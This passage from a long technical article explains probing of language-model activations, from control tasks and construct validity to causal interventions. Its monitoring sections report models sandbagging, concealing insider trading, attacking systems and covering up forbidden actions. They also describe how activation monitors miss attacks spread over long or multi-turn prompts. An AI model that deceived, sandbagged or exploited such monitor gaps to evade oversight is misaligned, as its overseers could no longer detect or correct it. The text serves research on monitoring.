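where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all later labels, each predicted by the latest probe. If the activations have a simple pattern that matches the labels, the probe finds it early and the message is short. A probe that has to memorise stays bad for a long time, and the message grows. In another version, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe costs more.

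On ELMo's bottom layer, which holds a vector for each word regardless of context, the probe was more accurate on the random control labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 302 kilobits for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the control labels, but none gave the control labels a shorter description length. Measuring description length rules out the possibility that a good score merely reflects a large probe with plenty of training data.

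### Untrained networks

Another check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised everything above them. A probe for parts of speech reached 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the random network and 97.8% on the trained one. The random layers alone therefore gave about two thirds of the trained network's improvement over the word vectors. These layers mix each word with its neighbours in an arbitrary way, and the probe learns to use the mixture. The two networks differ more clearly in description length, which was 294 kilobits for the random one and 192 for the trained one.

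Hewitt and Liang similarly found that a linear probe scored 96.3% on a random network and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the random network and 31.4 on the trained layer. This comparison can rule out that the network's design and word vectors explain the whole score. It supports the availability argument's claim that training made the property easier to read.

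None of these checks tests whether the network uses the concept, because they depend only on activations and labels, while use depends on what later layers do with those activations. If someone deleted every layer of BERT after the sixth, the activations at layer 6 would not change, and neither would the probe's accuracy, the usable information, the selectivity, the description length or the lead over a random network.

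### Are concepts directions?

Many researchers justify linear probes with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also found that people mean different things by the term.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, looks false. Several language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and others represent numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, including evidence of directions for sentiment, latitude and political perspective. But no experiment could refute it, because finding a feature that isn't a direction would leave open that others are.

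Lee and colleagues propose replacing the slogan with a claim about one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. They count the feature as linearly represented there if some linear readout has an average error below a stated tolerance. For example, someone might claim that a linear probe at the gap in layer 6 of BERT gets the subject's number wrong in at most 5% of Wikipedia sentences. The definition is meant to produce claims like this, which could turn out to be false. They define causal use separately, by the effect of editing the activation.

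The availability argument would be stronger if networks favoured linear encodings because later layers can read them with little computation, but Lee and colleagues call this explanation "largely speculative". Another possible explanation is how often terms appear together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whom Lee and colleagues cite, found linear encodings for relations whose terms often appear together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and CEO. It is also unclear why linear encodings seem clearest in the middle layers, when most of the theory concerns the last layer.

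Linear probes may even succeed when a concept has no direction of its own. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding up concept vectors loses structure. A sum of "boy", "keys", "singular" and "plural" leaves open which noun is singular. They propose that networks bind each item to a role, such as subject or object, by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and then add up the results for all the items. A linear map can undo the binding, and the probes they derived from this account performed about as well as trained ones on number sequences and simple sentences. A probe for grammatical number might therefore be reading "singular, as subject" rather than a free-standing direction for "singular". That would fit the earlier finding that BERT's directions for number differ between nouns and verbs.

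## Whether the probe's score tracks the concept or something correlated with it

A probe can pass all of these checks and still track something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. In ordinary English text, the noun nearest the verb is usually the subject or has the same number as the subject. A probe that tracked the nearest noun's number would therefore be right about the subject's number in most sentences, but it would label the subject of "the boy with the keys is here" as plural.

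A probe's score has *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the concept it is named after. This is a separate question from whether the network uses the concept. A score might perfectly measure whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural even though the network doesn't use that information. The network might also use the information while a badly trained probe measures something else.

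### Equal AUROC, different scores

Klein (2026) proves in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that how well a probe predicts cannot settle whether it is valid. Klein compares two scores, T and T + aN, where a is a number between 0 and 1. T is 1 if the target concept is present in a text and 0 if it is absent. N is defined the same way for a *nuisance*, a property other than the target that may be correlated with it.

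1. Under T + aN, every text with T = 1 scores at least 1, whatever N is.
2. Every text with T = 0 scores at most a, which is less than 1.
3. So T + aN ranks every text that has the concept above every text that lacks it. Its AUROC is 1, the same as for T alone.
4. If someone changes N from 0 to 1 and leaves T as it was, the score T stays put and the score T + aN rises by a.

Suppose T is good service in a restaurant review, N is good food, and a is 0.8. A review scores 1.8 if it praises both, 1 if it praises only the service, 0.8 if it praises only the food, and 0 if it praises neither. A cut-off at 0.9 labels all four correctly. This score and a pure measure of service would therefore have the same AUROC on any test set, however large. Changing the food while leaving the service alone would tell them apart.

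### Editing only the nuisance

Klein did this with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairings of a target with a nuisance. The restaurant reviews came with edits written by people. For the other texts, a language model made the changes, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography or turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts, and Klein kept only the pairs that both accepted, which left 86 of the 210 restaurant review pairs.

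In each setting, Klein trained 70 linear probes on data in which the nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time, then selected those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. The table gives the range of these probes' average shifts when only the nuisance changed. A shift of 1 equals the average gap between texts with and without the target concept. In the example above, the shift is a.

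| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

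The best service probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966. Nine probes matched it, and all of their scores moved more than halfway from one service class to the other when only the description of the food changed. Replacing neutral words with synonyms changed the scores very little, so editing alone doesn't explain the shifts.

Checking that the score responds to the target doesn't show whether it also responds to something correlated with the target. When the edits changed the service, which was the target, instead of the food, the scores of all probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, about as much as they should. But the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

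Most of this problem comes from the training data. In natural Amazon reviews, first-person references are about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein selected training reviews so that each feature was equally correlated with sentiment, the typical shift in the probe's score was 0.12–0.17 for first person and only 0.05–0.06 for negation. The probes learned a correlation between first person and sentiment that Klein had created by selecting the examples.

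Training on data that lacked the correlation eliminated most of the systematic effect. The shifts for biographies and Amazon reviews fell to within 0.08 of zero. In the restaurant reviews, they fell to 0.02–0.28 for Qwen, and some individual edits still raised scores noticeably while others lowered them. One reason may be that the directions for good service and good food are similar in these models. Their cosine was between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

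Another remedy is to choose among probes by how well they rank cases where the concept and the nuisance disagree, such as good food with bad service. When the candidates included probes that first remove the nuisance's direction, this rule reduced the shift in every setting, and AUROC fell by at most 0.007 on average. But the rule needs labels for the nuisance, so it only works for nuisances someone has already thought of.

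Another test used online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance feature. When the two were correlated in the training data, the probes with the highest AUROC tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

Some of Klein's evidence is weak because the judges were language models that often disagreed with each other. Two other models also rated 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty. The restaurant result is the most reliable because people wrote those edits and other people labelled them. Klein also says that the study measures what a score tracks in the text and doesn't establish what the model computes with it.

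### Decimal features and binary codes

A probe can also score well because the activations encode something that translates exactly into the labelled property. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* raises this problem for neuroscientists who use the features of a stimulus, such as a picture or a word, to decode patterns in brain scans. In its simulation, a decoder recovered the binary codes of numbers from the numbers' decimal features. The decoding worked because a systematic mapping connects the two number systems, not because the binary codes contain decimal digits.

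A similar case is easy to construct for a linear probe. Four binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 15. For example, 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 0 + 1. A probe with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 on the four digits computes the number itself, and a cut-off at 9.5 then separates numbers with two decimal digits from those with one. The probe therefore decodes the property "has two decimal digits" perfectly, even though the code doesn't use decimal digits.

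Klein's method could not detect this, because no edit changes a number's decimal form without also changing its binary form. The score validly measures a property of the input, but we can't infer from it the format in which the network stores that property. For example, BERT's activation at the gap might encode "a verb ending in -s goes here" instead of "the subject is singular", and a probe would score the same either way in present-tense sentences like the running example.

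### When a valid score is enough

Whether a probe also has to show that the network uses the concept depends on the probe's purpose. Some probes serve as monitors, which watch an AI system while it runs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger automatic safeguards or bring in a human reviewer before harm is done. The probe's score then has to rise when the system deceives someone or a user asks for help with an attack, and stay low otherwise. As with the sleeper-agent probes, the system need not use whatever the probe detects.

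A probe used as a monitor can still work if it tracks something correlated with the concept, as long as the correlation holds in deployment. Nobody can guarantee that it will, because users and tasks change.

Explaining a model's behavior requires more than a valid probe score. An investigator might claim that a model misled a customer because it represented the truth and chose to hide it. That claim is true only if the model's processing relied on its representation of the truth, which a valid score doesn't establish. If the score instead tracks something correlated with the truth, the investigator may end up testing whether the model relies on that correlate.

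### Deception probes under changed data

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built in 2025. They took simple statements of fact and used each one as the model's reply to two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe would not simply learn whether the statement was true.

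Despite its simple training data, the probe generalised well, reaching an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging). But it also sometimes fired on honest replies.

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe by the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, where it averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging. On known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. The choice of model may explain some of the drop from the 2025 results.

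Despite the low scores, something that distinguished honest from deceptive replies was almost perfectly decodable in nine of the ten datasets. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on those nine, but a direction found with the standard pair of instructions often did not capture that difference.

In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified this example correctly. Matching the instructions to the kind of deception raised the MASK score to 0.697 and the average over the ten datasets to 0.797, although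 these figures come from picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for that.

They also conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive, because the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. This doesn't follow, because an instruction to deceive changes several things besides intent. For example, it makes a true statement a violation of the instructions.

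von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that possibility among others. They had three language models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 responses. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo probe distinguished the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. However, all the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and all the false ones followed a character's, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. Another probe, which reads the activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

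They then built datasets in which truth conflicted with one suspected confounder at a time. To test compliance, they asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared the reply "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The Apollo probe scored 0.170, meaning it usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more honest. Seven of the eight earlier probes they tested scored below chance on this test, and the eighth gave inverted scores on several of the other tests.

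Von Klinski and colleagues used a fix similar to Klein's. They added training questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. A simple linear probe trained on this mixture scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. It also scored a perfect 1 on the nuisance tests, but this is less impressive because they had designed its training data to remove those nuisances.

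There are probably other nuisances that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three nuisance tests and still scored 0.171 on the characters.

The disagreement is partly about what the probe should detect. Natarajan and colleagues count alarms on fiction and harmless role-play as false positives. Von Klinski and colleagues want an alarm whenever a reply contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is playing a flat-earther, because the user sees the same falsehood either way. Both are reasonable aims for a monitor, but no score can satisfy both, so researchers have to define deception before they can ask whether a deception probe is valid.

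### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes for truth have the same problem, even though truth seems easier to define. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones.

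We would expect this from a probe that detects whether two things belong together. Such a probe would give "Oslo is in Norway" a high score because Oslo and Norway belong together, and "Oslo is not in Venezuela" a low score because Oslo and Venezuela don't, although both statements are true. In training data without negation, the statements that pair things that belong together are exactly the true ones, so testing on held-out samples of the same data could not show which property the probe tracks. The low score is the probe's error and is not evidence that the network itself made a mistake.

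The problem went away in the middle layers, where the probes generalised well to negated statements. The probes' scores on the kind of data they were trained on were already nearly perfect at layer 4, so those scores give little guidance about which layer to use. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that generalisation across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. If so, some of the early failures may be weak evidence about truth probes on larger models.

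A single truth direction that works across all tasks seems less likely. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes for truthfulness on different question-answering tasks and found that their directions were at right angles. When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the activation's numbers, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones, so it may be misleading to call any one of them a "truth probe."

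### Monitors in use in 2026

Companies have started to use activation monitors anyway, which can be sensible when the goal is detection. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes the company now runs on Gemini, its main language model. The researchers judge a probe only by the attacks it misses and the harmless requests it flags.

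Probes can still fail when the data changes. One simple probe scores every token linearly and averages the scores. After training on short prompts, it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts. Averaging explains this failure more than any nuisance variable does. If a harmful request takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it gets one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average.

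A different probe, which uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, was also trained only on short prompts. It still missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, but it missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

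Interest in such monitors is growing because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is increasingly concerned about this because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The company found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs some that use tools to translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

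Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on those copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, although probes could still decode the word inside the oracle. An oracle's failure to name a word is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent.

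The probes in this study identified the secret word almost perfectly from the activations of each copy of the model. But each copy had only one secret, and the same copies supplied both training and test examples, so a probe could get the word right just by distinguishing the copies from one another. Bersia and Gaintseva point this out, and it would explain why the probes worked even when the conversation had nothing to do with the secret.

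### From detection to explanation

Lindsey gives another reason for looking inside models. Anthropic has been investigating incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what drove the model's decision. A monitor that would have caught the incident doesn't necessarily reveal this. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception from activations and controlling it by changing them don't always go together.

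*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe can mislead an investigator. The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise skin cancers from photographs that did not contain the outline of a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to rely on that artifact. They then audited the unchanged classifier with new photographs, pasting the outline onto melanomas more and more often until its correlation with melanoma had risen from 0.30 to 0.94. The share of importance that a linear probe assigned to the outline rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts in the audit.

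## Use defined by intervention

A probe's score doesn't depend on the later layers, so testing whether the network uses a concept means changing an activation in the middle of a run and seeing whether the output changes. Davies and Khakzar (2024) discuss this approach as causal probing in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*.

### The definition and its conditions

A network uses a concept if changing what its activations encode about the concept, and little else, changes the output in the way expected from that change to the concept.

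Each part of this definition rules out a mistaken conclusion. If an intervention leaves the subject's number as readable as before, we can't conclude anything from an unchanged verb. Overwriting the whole activation with random values will probably change BERT's output, but only because it destroys everything the activation encoded. If the intervention makes the activation encode "plural", the probability of "open" should rise relative to "opens". A switch from "opens" to "closes" would not be evidence that BERT uses number, since both verbs are singular.

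Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, the source of the sentence about the boy with the keys, put numbers on how much an intervention changes. They train separate "validation probes" on separate data and apply them to the altered activation. For a change from singular to plural,

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

Here P* is the target, a 100% probability of "plural", and P̂ is the validation probe's output. δ is the distance between them, which with two labels is the difference in the probability of "plural". If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 80%, δ is 0.2 and completeness is 0.8.

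Their selectivity measures how little the intervention changes other properties, such as the number of "keys". (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks.) Suppose a validation probe gives "keys" a 0.9 probability of being plural before the intervention and 0.6 after. The probability moved by 0.3, a third of the 0.9 it could have moved, so selectivity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is close to 0 if either score is. This prevents an intervention that does nothing from scoring well on selectivity alone.

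### Three claims about use

"BERT uses number" can mean any of these:

1. BERT uses this probe direction. Changing the activation along w changes the verb.
2. BERT uses number at this layer and position. Some change to what the activation there encodes about number changes the verb, whether or not the change is along w.
3. BERT uses number somewhere in its processing.

Evidence that the network uses the probe direction supports all three claims, but evidence against this rules out very little, because the example sentence has 104 activations, each with many possible directions. Before the first layer, BERT can't be using number at the gap, because the mask token carries no information about number, but it may well be using number at "boy".

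The effect of an intervention can depend on where it is made. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image transformer that counts objects. They found that replacing an object's activation could change the count when done in the middle layers but not in the last ones. A claim about use should therefore name a layer and a position.

### A network with two units

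A tiny made-up network shows how the network can use a concept but not the probe direction. Let z be 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, with both equally common. One layer has two units:

unit 1 = z + noise

unit 2 = z

The output depends only on unit 1. It is "open" if unit 1 is above 0.5 and "opens" otherwise. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, the verb is right 97.7% of the time.

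Someone fits a linear probe for number on many sentences, with no penalty on large weights. Unit 2 predicts number perfectly and unit 1 could only add noise, so the probe puts nearly all its weight on unit 2. The probe's direction is roughly (0, 1), and its accuracy is 100%.

| Starting activation | Change | New activation | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, (0.9, 1) | Remove unit 2 | (0.9, 0) | Still "open" |
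| Singular, (0.1, 0) | Set unit 2 to 1 | (0.1, 1) | Still "opens" |
| Singular, (0.1, 0) | Replace unit 1 with the plural sentence's value | (0.9, 0) | Flips to "open" |

The network uses number at this layer, but it doesn't use the direction that the probe found. The probe still worked correctly, since it was trained only to predict the label.

### Removing a direction

Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues credit to Elazar and colleagues (2021), removes the information a probe has found and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. For a single probe direction w, the steps are:

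1. Fit a probe for number on stored activations.
2. In a new run, stop at the same layer and position and subtract the part of the activation that lies along w.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its verbs with those from ordinary runs.

The subtraction is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Take the earlier probe with w = (2, −1) and the activation h = (1.5, 0.5). Then h·w is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the formula subtracts half of w and leaves (0.5, 1). The weighted sum h̃·w is now 0. The same happens to every other activation, so the probe gives every sentence the same answer.

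A new probe might still find number along some other direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore fits another probe to what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats. In the two-unit network, INLP removes unit 2 first. The next probe predicts number from unit 1 with about 98% accuracy, so INLP removes unit 1 too. The network then outputs "opens" for every sentence, which is right only half the time. So INLP detects that the network uses number, although the final result alone doesn't show which direction mattered.

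The output is always "opens" because zero is unit 1's typical value for a singular subject, so setting the unit to zero signals a singular subject rather than removing information. Davies and Khakzar consider it sounder, where possible, to replace a component's output with its average over some reference data, because later parts of the network may depend on its usual value. The average of unit 1 is 0.5, which is exactly on the boundary between the two verbs.

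### Steering and setting the opposite value

Instead of removing information, a researcher can push the activation towards "plural". Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

The vector can be a probe's weight vector, with its sign chosen to point towards "plural". Another common choice is the difference in means, which is the average activation for plural sentences minus the average for singular ones. The two can have very different effects. In the two-unit network, the difference in means is (1, 1), because both units average 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Adding it to (0.1, 0) gives (1.1, 1), and the verb flips to "open". A probe that reads only the second unit has a weight vector along (0, 1), and adding any multiple of that vector has no effect on the verb.

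Steering makes the same push wherever the activation starts. *Setting the opposite value* fits the push to the sentence. For a linear probe, a simple way to do this is to reflect the activation across the probe's boundary:

h̃ = h − 2 ((w·h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

For the earlier probe, with b = −0.5, the activation (1.5, 0.5) moves to (−0.1, 1.3). Its score changes from 2 to −2, and the probability of "singular" falls from 88% to 12%. AlterRep similarly moves the activation to the other side of the boundary for each direction that INLP finds. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to follow, so other methods adjust the activation in many small steps, within a fixed limit, until the probe's answer changes.

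### Swapping activations between runs

*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, takes the new value from another run of the same network. For example, the base sentence could be "the boy with the keys ____ the door", and the source sentence, used in the other run, could be "the boys with the keys ____ the door".

1. Run BERT on the source and store its activation at the gap after, say, layer 6.
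2. Run BERT on the base up to the same point.
3. Replace the base activation with the stored one: h_base ← h_source.
4. Let BERT finish, and see whether the verb changes from "opens" to "open".

The network itself produced the inserted activation, which is an advantage over steering with an arbitrary strength. But the swap carries over everything the activation encodes, so the two sentences should differ in number and as little else as possible. Alternatively, the researcher can swap only the part that lies along a probe direction:

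h̃ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·w / ‖w‖²) w

This tests the direction itself. In the two-unit network it would change only unit 2, and the verb would stay the same.

The effect need not be all or nothing. Barez and colleagues describe a common measure of how far the patched run has moved from the base result towards the source result:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Suppose the score is the logarithm of how many times likelier "open" is than "opens". If it is −3 for the base, 2 for the source and 1 for the patched run, the swap recovers 4/5 of the difference between base and source.

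Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the network to get the verb right. Steering, setting the opposite value and swapping mainly test whether changing the information is sufficient to change the verb. The results can differ. If the output were "open" whenever either unit was above 0.5, setting unit 2 to 1 would be enough to produce "open" for a singular subject. Removing unit 2 when the subject is plural would usually make no difference, because unit 1 would still produce "open".

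"Sufficient" also has a stricter sense. Barez and colleagues call a circuit (a set of connected components) sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from a different run. Flipping a verb with one swap shows much less, since the rest of the network is working normally.

### What it means to implement a variable

These tests can show that grammatical number affects the verb, but they don't by themselves show what role it plays in the computation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make this point about removing a concept, which can show whether a model uses the concept but not how. Their theory defines what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm with named variables.

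The theory needs a high-level model, which is a small causal diagram that someone has written down in advance. For verb agreement it could be

subject → number → verb form

It also needs an *alignment*, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and translates that part's values into the variable's values. For example, it might assign "number" to one direction at the gap after layer 6, and translate values above a cut-off as "singular" and values below it as "plural".

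Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, x for an input, i for an intervention and τ for the translation from network to model. H is an abstraction of L if, for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers,

τ(L with i, run on x) = H with τ(i), run on τ(x)

On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, then compute the result in the diagram. If the two results always match, the network implements the diagram's variables. In the example of the boy with the keys, swapping in the plural value at the aligned direction must produce "open", because the diagram predicts "open" when number changes to plural.

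Real networks rarely meet this standard perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the model's prediction. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the model. If the base and source are always the same sentence, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Testing behaviour is therefore a weak special case of this measure, because the swaps change nothing inside the network.

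In this framework, a linear probe is a proposed alignment between number and the direction w, and swaps can test whether it holds.

### Learning the direction from interventions

Researchers can also skip the probe and use the outcomes of swaps to find the direction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS). They motivate it with a small network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden units mix the inputs, as if someone had rotated the axes by 20 degrees:

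h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. We can test whether the network stores p separately from q by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's p should turn the base into (1, 1) and make the output "true". But swapping in its h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false", so h₁ is not p. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly p and q. Swapping the first of these and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true". The network therefore stores p separately, along a direction that mixes both units.

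In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer and position, and the number of coordinates to swap.
2. Pick many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the high-level model to work out what the output should be after each swap.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish, and adjust the rotation so that the output comes closer to the prediction.

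Like probing, DAS leaves the network's weights frozen. The researcher still has to know whether each subject is singular or plural to work out the predictions. But DAS looks for a direction along which swapping makes the network behave as predicted, rather than one that predicts the label. The coordinates that DAS doesn't assign to any variable keep the base input's values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a place for activity irrelevant to the behaviour. A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates a variable needs.

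Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to answer "true" when the objects are equal in both of two pairs (A, A, B, B) or in neither (A, B, C, D), and "false" when they are equal in only one (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. In the best of three runs, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that had 100% interchange accuracy. A search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the network encoded whether each pair was equal, but not in separate neurons.

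High interchange accuracy doesn't always show what the activation contains. In the same study, a version of BERT predicted whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But a second search split these coordinates almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The activation seems to have stored the two words, with later layers computing the relation. The same kind of split failed in the network that compared pairs, which is better evidence that this network had computed equality itself.

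In the two-unit network, swapping along unit 2, the probe direction, gives an interchange accuracy of 50%, because the verb never changes. Swapping unit 1 gives 97.7%, but swapping along a direction halfway between the two units gives 99.8%. The halfway swap changes unit 1 by half the sentences' difference in unit 1 plus half their difference in unit 2. This leaves unit 1 at the source's z plus the average of the two sentences' noise, which is usually smaller than the noise in either. DAS would therefore select the halfway direction, even though unit 2 has no effect on the output. A direction found by DAS can thus control the output well without being the direction the network uses.

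## Experiments that compare decodability with use

In the invented two-unit network, a perfect probe finds a direction that the network doesn't use. Real networks contain such directions too, and they also use some information that a linear probe can barely decode. Sometimes a probe does find a direction that controls the output. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the network uses the information being probed for.

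### Properties that are useless for the task

A property that never varies in the training data cannot help a network perform its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used this fact to train networks for which a chosen property was useless. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

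They selected the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar sets in which every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) or every object was singular (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on random samples of the same sizes from the full collection, in which tense and number varied.

They then froze the networks and probed them on other sentences, with both labels equally common. Words that were associated with a label in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, so memorising them could not help the probe. The table gives the scores for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time (here in both directions). Its activations were averaged over each sentence.

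| Property | Probe accuracy if the property varied in training | Probe accuracy if it never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The scores are nearly the same, so the networks must have encoded tense and number for some reason other than their usefulness for the task. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues gave this network random embeddings and trained it on all the pairs, the score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even networks that started with random embeddings encoded tense about equally well whether or not it had varied in training.

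They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, where the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, even though it had nothing to do with the answer. Probes did worse on networks whose activations had fewer dimensions, which suggests that a network with spare capacity is more likely to keep irrelevant information.

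These experiments by Ravichander and colleagues are good evidence that a probe can decode a property the network never had a reason to use. They don't directly prove that the network ignores tense, because the researchers did not intervene on its activations. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still react to a present-tense one.

### Removing what the probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection to remove linguistic properties from the activations of BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted a masked word correctly. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. As another, they gave the true labels for the removed property to BERT's output step and retrained that step to see whether accuracy recovered.

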